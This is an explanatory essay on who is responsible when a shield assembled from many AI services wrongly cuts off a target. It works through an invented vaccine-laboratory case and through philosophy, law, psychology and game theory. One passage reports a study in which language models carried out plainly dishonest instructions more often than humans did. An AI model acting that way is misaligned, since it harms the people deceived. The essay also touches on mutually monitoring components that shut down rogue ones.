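# Accountability for protective actions taken by many AI services with no single decider

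## Defences built from many AI services

A civilizational shield is a standing system that detects threats to society and acts against them. It might watch for someone assembling a pathogen or a swarm of armed drones, and respond by cutting off supplies, blocking communications, or disabling or destroying machines. A single powerful operator could run the whole shield, or a society could build it from many narrow AI systems, each with one task and many with different owners. In the second case, a protective action would result from the systems' combined outputs, and quite possibly nobody would have ordered it.

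Some of those actions will hit innocent targets. When a police officer arrests the wrong person, the victim can start with the officer and work up the chain of command. With a shield of many parts, it is much less clear who had the right to permit the action, who has to explain it and who pays for the damage. An arrangement that no one can seize may also be hard to correct. Nobody has built a full shield of this kind, but the idea is forty years old, and automated flagging, scoring and blocking are already ordinary technology.

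### Active shields and AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described active shields in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machinery that builds things atom by atom. His main worry was the replicator, a microscopic self-copying machine that a careless or hostile designer might release. He thought that stopping everyone from developing such machines would take totalitarian policing, and that no fixed wall would hold against organised malice. Instead of a wall, he proposed defensive nanomachines that would actively fight dangerous replicators inside the territory they protect, somewhat as white blood cells fight infection.

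Drexler then extended the term to any automated or semi-automated system that protects without threatening. His example is a system in orbit. Its sensors detect the launch of a thousand missiles, its software assesses the launch as an attempted first strike, and its weapons try to destroy the missiles. Because the system fires only at massive flights of missiles, its builders cannot use it to start a war or blockade space. It could even lack any means of telling one side's missiles from the other's. It would operate outside "the day-to-day command of anyone's generals" and would protect both sides, much as a mountain range did in earlier wars. Other governments could inspect key designs, components and production steps to check what the system would not do.

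This design has no decider, meaning a person or body that considers a particular protective action and can alone order or refuse it. Instead, the shield's makers set a standing rule in advance for when it acts. Drexler saw this as the attraction, since people have good reason to fear weapons that fire on somebody's whim. But the makers must put every judgement about what counts as an attack into the rule. This may be tolerable for missiles, because hardly anything innocent looks like a thousand simultaneous launches. It is more of a problem in biology, where a laboratory making a vaccine and a laboratory making a weapon can buy much the same materials.

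Drexler also expected his shield to have an owner. He thought some "leading force", under the effective control of one government or a group of them, would reach the technology first and build the shields from a position of overwhelming advantage. Elsewhere, the same book describes a more distributed system, an "Agora" of independent programs that sell one another services. Most of these programs would be simple and specialized. The system would be hard for any group to seize and abuse because many people would have written the programs and many machines would run them.

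He developed that idea much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he called it comprehensive AI services. Drexler started from the tasks AI systems perform, whereas most writers on advanced AI had pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals. A service is an AI system limited to one task, such as flagging, scoring or blocking. In his favourite example, a very good translation system might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then it stops. Complex services combine specialised ones, and some services only aggregate and coordinate others. A large enough collection, including a service that develops new services, could match a general-purpose agent in ability without being one. Drexler argued that AI-based security services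 could safely constrain even superintelligent agents.

None of this rules out human decision-makers. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler took military planning as a hard case and supposed that AI services would offer options to human commanders, who would choose how to trade the effect on the enemy against civilian deaths and international opinion. Commanders would not want to give up their power, and strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave them time to choose. Tactics at machine speed may not leave that time, and blocking an attack in progress looks more like tactics. A shield made of services could still have a decider. Leaving one out requires a further argument, either that there is no time to decide or that nobody can safely hold the power to decide.

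Drexler's account is outdated in one respect that matters for shields. He expected a specialised system behind each service, but one general large language model now commonly does many of these jobs. Two services with different names and owners may therefore use the same model and make the same mistakes.

### The case against a central power

The argument from distrust appears at length in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies. The chapter proposes a "multipolar active shield" and describes two traps. In the first, "small kills all", cheap and widely available technology lets fewer and fewer people cause more and more destruction, until somebody who wants to wreck civilization has the means to do it. The second trap is the obvious remedy, a world government that monitors everyone with access to dangerous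 technology and strikes quickly when it finds a threat.

A world government would need unprecedented surveillance and weapons, and some of its members would be as malicious as the people it guards against. The greater the power, the harder people compete for it, and the less likely it is that all the competitors mean well. Good officials would become targets for extortion. The economist Robin Hanson adds that a single ruling power is a single point of failure, so if it destroyed itself, it could destroy everyone. States that fear a world government may also attack while it is still forming.

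The Foresight Institute concedes that the last of these worries also applies to a multipolar shield, since each side may fear that the other will deploy first. It offers no simple answer. The arguments about competition and capture do seem to favour dispersal, because a shield with many owners gives more people a little power and leaves no single prize worth capturing.

In the proposed design, widely deployed sensors collect encrypted data about dangerous technologies. The network reveals nothing to humans unless the data meet criteria that the parties agreed beforehand, much as a bomb-sniffing dog signals explosives but nothing else in a bag. When the data meet those criteria, robotic enforcement systems respond. The components also monitor one another, and if one goes rogue or uses force illegitimately, the others shut it down. The institute calls this a "mutually suspicious" system and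 compares it to a blockchain, in which corruptible participants keep a shared record accurate by checking each other's copies. It wants the rules to be open source, and the system to be simulated and tested before all parties deploy it simultaneously. It also admits to a "great fear" that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

Mutual suspicion defends against components that break the rules, but it does much less when every component follows the rules and the result is still wrong. The chapter comes close to this difficulty when it discusses what blockchain developers call the oracle problem. An automated system replaces a question about the world with a procedure for judging electronic evidence, and that procedure can be no better than the sensors that feed it. The institute mostly responds by calling for more people to work on the problem.

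Rejecting a central power is also different from rejecting human judgement in individual cases. The same chapter credits Stanislav Petrov with helping to prevent a nuclear war in 1983, when he disregarded a Soviet warning system that had falsely detected five incoming American missiles. Petrov was judging a single alarm and had no power to govern, so the arguments about capture and extortion, which count against a world government, have little force against someone in his position. The institute expects people to disappear from that position mainly because robotic enforcement is so much cheaper, and it considers the loss of human "friction" against corrupt orders a danger.

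### Services and principals

The many services that make up a shield can all have the same principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf a service runs and who can change or stop it. A national agency might own a thousand services and let a standing rule trigger them, so that no official considers a particular target. Anyone the shield harms still knows to complain to the agency. The agency can raise the threshold, replace a bad detector or turn everything off in an afternoon, without asking anyone else.

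The "problem of many hands" in the literature concerns outcomes to which many people or organisations contributed, so a thousand services under one owner do not raise it. Two services can be enough to raise it if they have different principals and neither principal can change the other's system. One service can also have several principals, as when the members of a consortium pay for a shared detector and must vote on any change.

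The number of services and what they share affect how errors arise and combine, while the number of principals affects who can be asked to correct them. Advocates of a multipolar shield need many principals, because a thousand components that monitor each other for one owner do not restrain that owner.

### The laboratory case

In an invented example, two organisations run services that look for signs of biological weapons work. A third runs a service that combines their reports into one published probability. A fourth sells synthetic DNA, and a fifth rents out cloud computing. Under a standing rule, the DNA supplier and the cloud host automatically cut off any customer whose published probability goes above an agreed threshold of 80%.

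One day both detectors report a 70% chance that a vaccine laboratory is making a weapon. The combining service starts from even odds, treating guilt and innocence as equally likely before any report. It also assumes that the detectors are independent, so if the laboratory is harmless, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. The calculation is as follows.

- A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33 to 1.
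- Given even starting odds, each report multiplies the odds by 2.33. Two independent reports give 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44 (from unrounded figures).
- Odds of 5.44 to 1 correspond to a probability of 5.44 / 6.44, or 84%.

The service publishes 84%. The DNA supplier stops its deliveries, the cloud host closes the laboratory's account, and a batch of vaccine is lost.

The laboratory was making only vaccine. Both detectors had come to rely on the same faulty list, so the second report added no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. The threshold was 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so the second report had to multiply the odds by at least 1.71 to justify the cut-off. Even a second report with some evidence of its own could have fallen short.

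This was a wrongful neutralization, meaning a protective action that either targets something that poses no threat or does far more harm than the threat justifies. Such actions can happen without any malfunction. A shield that acts whenever the probability of a threat passes 80% will still hit innocent targets up to one time in five, even if its probabilities are accurate. The laboratory case is awkward because the evidence fell short of the shield's own standard, yet no organisation departed from its specification. The detectors reported their estimates, the combining service applied its formula, and the supplier and the host followed the rule. Components watching one another for misconduct would have found none. There was also no single decider. The supplier and the cloud host could each have refused their own part, but neither could have called off the whole action, and nobody at either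 company considered the laboratory.

### Four questions about the lost batch

"Who is responsible?" runs together several questions, and the answers can name different parties.

Authority is the right, in law or morality, to order or permit a protective action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised in 2025), which deals with states, distinguishes this normative authority from *de facto* authority, which a body has when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right. The right itself might take three forms. A body may have only the liberty to rule, meaning that it does no wrong in issuing and enforcing directives. It may have the power to impose duties on others by issuing directives. Or it may have a full right to rule, which combines the liberty and the power with a claim to its subjects' obedience. These distinctions apply reasonably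 well to laboratories. A DNA supplier may be free to turn a laboratory away, but that freedom does not oblige the laboratory to stop work or forbid another supplier to serve it.

The entry also contrasts theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, with practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority, and a published probability of 84% has at most that. The standing rule turned that probability into a command. Whoever adopted the rule needed the right to do so, and even a flawless combining service could not have given them that right.

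Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct afterwards to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may also face consequences, from a fine to public embarrassment, but the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a failing may leave the sanction to parliament. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because somebody still has to judge the conduct that is revealed. The Foresight Institute wants a recorder in every automated system able to kill, with the footage made public after a delay, and would accept twenty years as a start. Such footage would help a forum a good deal but would not replace its judgement.

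Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition to AI and finds that too often people can neither question nor sanction today's systems. So for now, the actors in the laboratory case are the five organisations. Each could give a truthful account of itself. The cloud host could show that the published figure was above 80%, and the combining organisation could show its arithmetic. The possible forums Bovens lists include courts, parliaments, auditors, professional bodies and civil groups, and each of the five organisations may already answer to several of these. But there may be no single forum that can question all five about the same lost batch.

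The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* defines being morally responsible for something as being worthy of praise, blame or a similar reaction for it. The entry distinguishes this from having duties and from merely being a cause. All five organisations helped to cause the loss, but whether anyone deserves blame depends mainly on what people knew or should have known about the list, and on what they could have done.

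Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often follows fault but does not always require it. A company can owe damages under a contract it tried its best to keep, and an insurer pays for accidents it had no part in. An organisation can also be liable without anyone first identifying the employee at fault. Bovens notes that most Western legal systems accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law.

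With a few more details, authority, accountability, blame and the duty to pay compensation each fall on a different party in this case. Suppose that a health ministry approved the 80% rule under a valid statute, and so holds the authority. The organisation behind the combining service is accountable because the statute makes it report to an inspectorate, which can question it and suspend its licence. An engineer at one of the detection companies is to blame, having noticed months earlier that both detectors used the same list and kept quiet to avoid a delay. The DNA supplier did nothing wrong but has to pay, because it had promised the laboratory compensation for any interruption, whatever the cause. Without the engineer, there might be nobody to blame, but the ministry's authority, the inspectorate's powers and the supplier's debt would be unchanged. If there were no inspectorate, the laboratory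 might be compensated without ever learning why it lost the batch.

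## The problem of many hands

In the version of the laboratory case with the silent engineer, it was obvious who was to blame. People who investigate real disasters, however, tend to find dozens of people who each did something slightly wrong, or nothing wrong, and whose contributions are hard to separate. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, and writers on computing and AI have since adopted the phrase.

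### Thompson on public officials

Thompson argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to any policy, it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Philosophers who wrote about politics at the time often pictured a leader alone with a terrible choice, which Thompson thought left out this pervasive feature of modern government. He rejected the two usual responses to the difficulty, which were to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group.

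Blaming the person at the top is practical because everyone knows in advance who that is. But a minister may have known nothing of a subordinate's mistake and had little power to prevent it. Blaming the minister can also hinder efforts to find out what happened. Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little for it, at least in politics, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops. In the laboratory case, the minister who approved the 80% rule could quickly make such a statement, but the faulty list might still stay in use for years. A shield with five independent principals also has no one at the top, because the minister does not run the detectors and cannot dismiss anyone who does.

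Blaming the group spares investigators from singling out individuals, and it holds responsible the party best able to pay compensation and make reforms. But if only the group is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. An engineer who had protested about the shared list would be judged the same as one who had hidden it. Fines and reforms also reach individuals in the end, because people have to bear the cost and carry out the reforms. Thompson doesn't object to suing or fining organisations, and he accepts that an organisation may sometimes be the only feasible defendant, but he objects to stopping there. In *Restoring Responsibility*, he says that blaming the organisation or "the system" is one of the most common ways for officials to avoid taking responsibility themselves. In the laboratory case, five organisations follow a common rule, so there is no single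 organisation to blame.

He replaced both models with personal responsibility. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These are ordinary moral criteria. His original claim is that they apply much more widely within organisations than people suppose, once one looks closely at the excuses.

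Suppose that cutting off either the DNA or the computing would have been enough to ruin the vaccine. The supplier and the cloud host can then each truthfully say that the batch would have been lost anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" works for one, it works for everybody, and then nobody is responsible for the harm. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that test both companies caused the loss. Both detectors did too, and more simply, because if either report had been missing, the probability would have stayed at 70% and nothing would have happened.

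Being a cause is different from being at fault, though people find the two hard to separate. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, mention that NHS England tells its investigators to avoid the word "cause" because it sounds like blame. They think investigators need the word, but must make clear that blame requires more than causation.

Thompson's approach has the most force against a shield when the excuse is ignorance. An executive can be negligent without having foreseen a particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were likely and a competent person would have guarded against them. Two detectors relying on the same data is a common mistake, and an organisation whose whole business is combining reports ought to look for it. Its defence that it applied the formula correctly is therefore weaker than it first appears. Compulsion is usually a weak excuse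 too, because officials who say they had no choice generally mean that they disliked their options. A DNA supplier whose regulator obliged it to join the scheme might still have insisted on telephoning customers before cutting them off.

Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. They may find that nobody is responsible for "the loss of the vaccine" but that a few identifiable people are responsible for failing to check where the detectors got their data.

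He concedes that this has limits. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators can assign individuals all the blame they deserve and still find that it adds up to much less than the harm. For the future, he proposes that somebody independent and well informed should monitor how an organisation is arranged, and change it or recommend changes. If the same structural fault causes harm again, everyone will know who failed to deal with it. He admits that this adds more hands, but their duties are more precisely defined.

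His evidence is three case studies, which he offers as illustrations. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals and ended up diagnosing a "failure of imagination", which left no particular person with anything to fix. The commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, by contrast, traced the immediate causes to a series of identifiable mistakes. The oil spill is the better precedent for a shield because several companies were involved, but a government regulator oversaw them all and could have required changes. An overseer appointed inside one detection company could correct that company's procedures but could not make its rival use a different list.

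### Software and its suppliers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the argument to computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revised for machine learning.

The problem of many hands is one barrier to accountability, and Nissenbaum found it at several levels at once. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, and separate teams write separate modules. Finished programs depend on other companies' programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in the connection between hardware and code. Machine learning divides the work further. One group defines the task, another trains the model, and others choose among the results and monitor the model in use. Any of these groups may have started from a pre-trained model that was also built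 by many people.

Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since a statistical system makes errors even when it works as designed. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, the developers can say that some misses were always expected. If up to one in five cut-offs at the 80% threshold will hit the innocent, the owners of a shield can likewise say that each wrongful cut-off was within the expected error rate.

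That excuse overlaps with the third barrier, blaming the computer. An error rate can seem unavoidable even though it reflects people's choices. Somebody chose 80% and could have chosen 95%, which would have meant missing more real threats. The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in their systems, refuse outside audits by citing trade secrecy, and disclaim responsibility for the consequences in their terms of service.

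Cooper and colleagues think all of this can change. They consider tracing a harm back through pre-trained components a difficult but solvable technical problem. They also point out that computer scientists came to expect developers to correct for biased data, when they could have accepted discriminatory models as unavoidable. This is one encouraging example, and the change took years of outside pressure.

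All this could still describe a single large company. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) examine the arrangement a multipolar shield would have, where data pass between systems that different organisations own and control. One company's sensor feeds another's analysis, which feeds a third's decision. Typically no one controls the whole chain. The organisations in it may never have decided to work together, and the route may change each time, depending on the data. A fault in one system passes to companies downstream that cannot see where it came from.

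Their most useful idea here is the "accountability horizon". An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but often nothing beyond that. In the laboratory case, the DNA supplier knows the combining service and may know which detectors it uses, but the faulty list is a further step away. The supplier could therefore assess its risks conscientiously and still miss the fault in the list, while the people who compiled the list might not know that anyone used it to cut off laboratories. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can reliably assess a system's risks, because nobody knows enough about both how it was made and how it is used.

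*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks do not exist in any one supplier's product and arise only when products interact. The double-counted evidence is an example, because either detector alone was harmless at 70%, which is below the threshold. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems sensible, but in the laboratory case these criteria point to different parties, because the detection companies were best placed to know about the list while the combining organisation was best placed to do something about it.

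An investigator would also have to decide what kind of mistake to look for. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75. If the payment later proves fraudulent, the model may have been wrong, the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment, or the two may have been poorly matched. Different teams often keep the relevant records, in different formats. The same three mistakes are possible with the laboratory's 84% and its threshold of 80%, but there the records are split between companies instead of teams.

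The problem is not hopeless, for two reasons. First, Cobbe and colleagues stress that some members of a chain matter more than others, and that a few big cloud providers sit at several points in many chains at once. There may be fewer hands than there seem to be, and regulators could start with the ones that recur. Second, nobody knows how often a typical chain extends beyond its members' horizons. The account of supply chains rests largely on reasoning from examples, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations as relatively underdeveloped.

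### Gaps, voids and crumple zones

Writers on AI use several other terms for harms that nobody properly answers for, and often use them loosely. Changing the laboratory case so that each problem occurs alone helps distinguish them.

To isolate the problem of many hands, suppose that every mistake was human, foreseeable and small. One engineer didn't record where the list came from. Another skipped a test for overlapping sources because a deadline was close, and a manager at the combining organisation assumed independence because it made the arithmetic easier. Each deserves some blame, but it is hard to find them across five companies and decide how much each lapse mattered. Good records and a determined investigator would make this much easier.

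A responsibility gap is a harm for which no human seems blameworthy because nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the machine did. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument was that a machine which goes on learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that its maker never wrote and its operator cannot predict, and that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found that none could fairly bear responsibility for an atrocity, and concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. To get a gap alone, imagine that one careful engineer builds, tests and runs a whole shield. After years of good behaviour, the detector reacts to a harmless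 pattern in the laboratory's orders that no reasonable test would have included. There is one pair of hands, with complete records, and still apparently nobody to blame. (Several philosophers deny this, usually because the engineer chose to run the risk.)

A responsibility void is a collective outcome for which no single member of the group is responsible, because of how the group's decision was structured. It can occur without any machines. Suppose that three officials may cut off a laboratory only if it holds a listed pathogen, has no valid permit and has refused an inspection. They vote on each condition separately, by secret ballot, and the order goes out automatically if all three conditions win a majority. The first official doubts that the laboratory holds a listed pathogen, the second thinks its permit is valid, and the third doubts that it refused an inspection. Each accepts the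 other two conditions, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the order goes out, although each official thinks one of the conditions has not been met.

| Condition | Official 1 | Official 2 | Official 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a listed pathogen | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
| Has no valid permit | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
| Refused an inspection | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 2–1 |
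| Cut off the laboratory? | Would refuse | Would refuse | Would refuse | Cut off |

All three would have refused if anyone had asked them the whole question. Each voted honestly on reasonable evidence, and the minutes show who did what. The philosopher Philip Pettit has called something close to this a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought that such conclusions were too hasty, as was Thompson's claim about many hands. In this example, one might reasonably ask whether whoever designed the ballot is responsible. Formal theorists have since worked out which voting rules leave responsibility voids, where no individual is responsible for the outcome.

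In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase and developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. To isolate the problem, suppose that one company runs the shield and employs a clerk who can veto any cut-off. A manager has cut the time for each veto from ten minutes to five seconds and removed everything from the screen except the probability. The laboratory loses its vaccine, and the company dismisses the clerk, although the manager is easy to identify as the culprit and the machine did nothing unpredictable. Putting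 a human in the loop is a popular answer to responsibility gaps, but as Porter and colleagues note, it can create a moral crumple zone.

*Uncovering the gap*, a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, argues that the responsibility gap from AI is not a separate problem. It claims that either the gap reduces to the problem of many hands, or one has to give up on individual responsibility and accept that collectives can be responsible agents.

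The first half is fairly convincing as a description of most real systems. The lone engineer is a fiction, because an actual engineer would use other people's data, software and pre-trained models, which brings back the problem of many hands. But if all those people were careful too, an investigator would have more people to examine, still no one could have foreseen the error, and the gap would remain. The second half is not much stronger. One could treat the engineer and everyone else involved as a single responsible agent, but that agent could not have foreseen the error either, so it is unclear why blaming it would be fairer. The two problems also call for different measures, and a shield could easily need both. Records and clear duties help with many hands, while an unforeseeable error calls for tighter limits on what the machine may do.

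### Whether people take less care

Thompson's worry was about what happens after a harm. Many hands may also make the harm more likely in the first place, if people who share an act take less care over it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility: people feel less responsible because others are involved. (Formal theorists use the phrase for something else, two or more agents being responsible for one outcome.)

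The classic evidence is about helping strangers. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 effect sizes from over 7,700 participants and found that other people's presence made an individual less likely to help. The overall effect was a modest −0.35 standard deviations, and it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined whether anyone helped at all, using security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A larger group may therefore be more likely to help even if each member is less likely to. Similarly, having many AI services watch for threats could help a shield catch real ones, but if any one service can trigger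 action, it also raises the chance of a false alarm.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can escape blame by delegating. Participants played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to the first and second players and one each to two recipients, or leave the choice to the second player. One of the recipients could then pay to deduct points from the others. When the second player chose the unfair split, recipients aimed most of their punishment at that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. The prospect of punishment was also a strong motive to delegate.

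Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman extended this result in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013). In their version, delegating ruled out a fair result, because the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Delegators still escaped some of the punishment, and recipients punished the intermediary more than when the delegator chose directly. This looks much like a small-scale moral crumple zone. The extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only trigger a random draw. If this holds outside the experiment, a clerk who chooses among bad options is more exposed to blame than one who only presses "start". Neither experiment involved a machine that chose for itself, and blame in a ten-minute game is very different from blame in a public inquiry.

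People may also take less care when their own choice seems not to matter. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech examined this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In one condition, each participant could either take money and let a mouse die or give up the money and save it. In the other, groups of eight decided at the same time about eight mice, and all the mice died if anyone took the money. A significantly larger share of participants took the money in the groups.

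If each of the other seven participants has a 50% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is 1 in 128, so one person's refusal would save the mice less than 1% of the time. Participants' beliefs about whether they were pivotal explained much of the effect. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, about charitable donations, where it grew when participants repeated the task. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan found that outside observers also consider pivotality, judging responsibility both by how important a contributor seemed beforehand and by how much difference the contribution made.

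The mouse experiment corresponds to a shield in which any one detector can trigger the cut-off. In the laboratory case, by contrast, the threshold required both reports, so each detection company was pivotal, though the companies may not have known it. With twenty detectors and a threshold that most targets comfortably exceed, the staff behind each detector would have good reason to think that their own accuracy made no difference.

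In *Beyond Self-Serving Bias* (2017), Frederike Beyer and colleagues tested whether people's attention to results changes when someone else could also have acted. Participants had to stop a rolling marble before it crashed, and lost fewer points the longer they waited. On some trials, another player could also stop it. Even when it was obvious that they had stopped the marble themselves, participants reported less control over the result if the other player could have acted. A brain signal that normally follows bad outcomes was also weaker, which the researchers read as a sign that participants monitored the results less closely. This counts against the idea that people merely make excuses afterwards, but the evidence is indirect because a weaker signal doesn't show that participants missed mistakes.

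In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues directly measured how many defects people missed when inspecting circuit boards. Some participants worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already checked and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent plenty of time and looked over almost the whole surface of the boards, so a supervisor watching them would not have noticed a problem. The experiment had only 42 participants, but of all these studies it is the most similar to a person checking a shield's alerts.

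*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only set the machine a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% were honest. Setting a goal let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. In other studies in the paper, language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions.

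The compliance figures come from long-outdated models, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about people may stay valid for longer, but it concerns a single principal and a machine, so it is evidence about delegation, not about many hands. It is still relevant to how organisations instruct their services. A company that tells its detector to "minimise missed threats" has accepted more false alarms without anyone having to write that down.

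None of these experiments tested an organisation running an automated service. The presence of other detectors can affect a detector's errors only through the people who choose its data, test it and maintain it. Those people work over months or years, under contracts and with customers to lose. A company might test less because it expects the combining service to catch its mistakes, or test more because a false alarm attributed to it would be embarrassing. To find out, researchers would have to compare the error rates of services whose owners knew that others were watching the same targets with those of services whose owners believed they were the only ones.

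## How the rule for combining services shares out responsibility

Even if every company behind a shield took great care, some mistakes would still happen, and the rule that combines the services would affect who is responsible for them. A shield might act only when all its services agree, when most of them do, or when any one raises an alarm. Theorists have modelled such rules as games and proved that, unless somebody is in effect a dictator, some outcomes will have nobody responsible for them. They have also proved that nobody can fully allocate responsibility once the AI systems in a feedback loop are autonomous enough. How far these results apply to a shield depends heavily on what "responsible" means in each.

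In these models, an agent is anything with a choice, including software. Jiang and Naumov (2025) note in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass, for now, to its owners and manufacturers. A "responsible" service is therefore best read as one whose principal may be accountable.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

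Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point along the way, it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. They take this from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its usual wording in 1969, in an article arguing that it is false.)

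Their main example is the American procedure for launching Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president has to authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch alone. Now suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the president decides not to retaliate. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused to turn a key, and neither officer could have guaranteed one either, so nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap, but it is the kind of void that the three officials' ballot seemed to produce.

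An agent is a "dictator" at a given point if it can guarantee either outcome from there. A decision procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every possible course of events passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. The dictator need not be the same agent each time, and no election is required. For example, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. The dean is always responsible for the result, even when the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the matter the other way at the start. The committee members are never responsible.

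Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure leaves no void exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem assumes that there are only two outcomes and that everyone knows all the earlier moves, though several agents may move at once. Half of it is easy, because a dictator could have guaranteed the other outcome and so is responsible for whatever happens. The other half takes a short argument:

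- Suppose that some course of events never passes through a dictator. Find the earliest point on it at which anyone can guarantee a result. (If there is no such point, the course already ends in a void.)
- Say that a detector can guarantee a cut-off at that point. It cannot also guarantee that the laboratory stays connected, or it would be a dictator.
- Events can therefore unfold so that the detector keeps pressing for a cut-off and never gains the power to prevent one. Nobody else gains that power either, because two agents cannot hold guarantees of opposite results at the same time.
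- The shield cuts the laboratory off, and at no point could anyone have ensured that it would not.

The theorem requires somebody to be responsible for both outcomes, but a society might mainly want somebody responsible for wrongful cut-offs, and that does not require a dictator. The missile procedure, for example, has three responsible people for every launch. A rule can also make exactly one party responsible. Suppose that a cut-off needs the DNA supplier's approval and a flag from at least one of two detectors, and that all three act simultaneously. Only the supplier could have prevented a given cut-off whatever the others did, so it alone is responsible for the wrongful ones. It is not a dictator, since it cannot cut anybody off without a flag. Under this rule, however, nobody is responsible when the shield misses a real threat.

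The theorem also fails if there is a third outcome. Suppose a screening service removes one of three options (supply the laboratory, delay its order or cut it off) and the supplier picks from the other two. The screening service is always responsible, because it could have removed whichever option the supplier picked, yet neither of them can guarantee whichever outcome it chooses. The theorem may therefore not apply to a shield that can hold an order for review.

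Services also rarely know everything that the others have done. Naumov and Tao allow for this by counting an agent as responsible only if it knew how to guarantee the other outcome. If Bob has to draw one of two straws and cannot see which is short, he is not responsible for drawing the short one, even though drawing the other would have saved him. With this requirement, void-free procedures no longer match elected dictatorships exactly. But every void-free procedure still has, on each course of events, somebody who could bring about either outcome and who knows how to bring about at least one of them.

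### Avoiding shared responsibility

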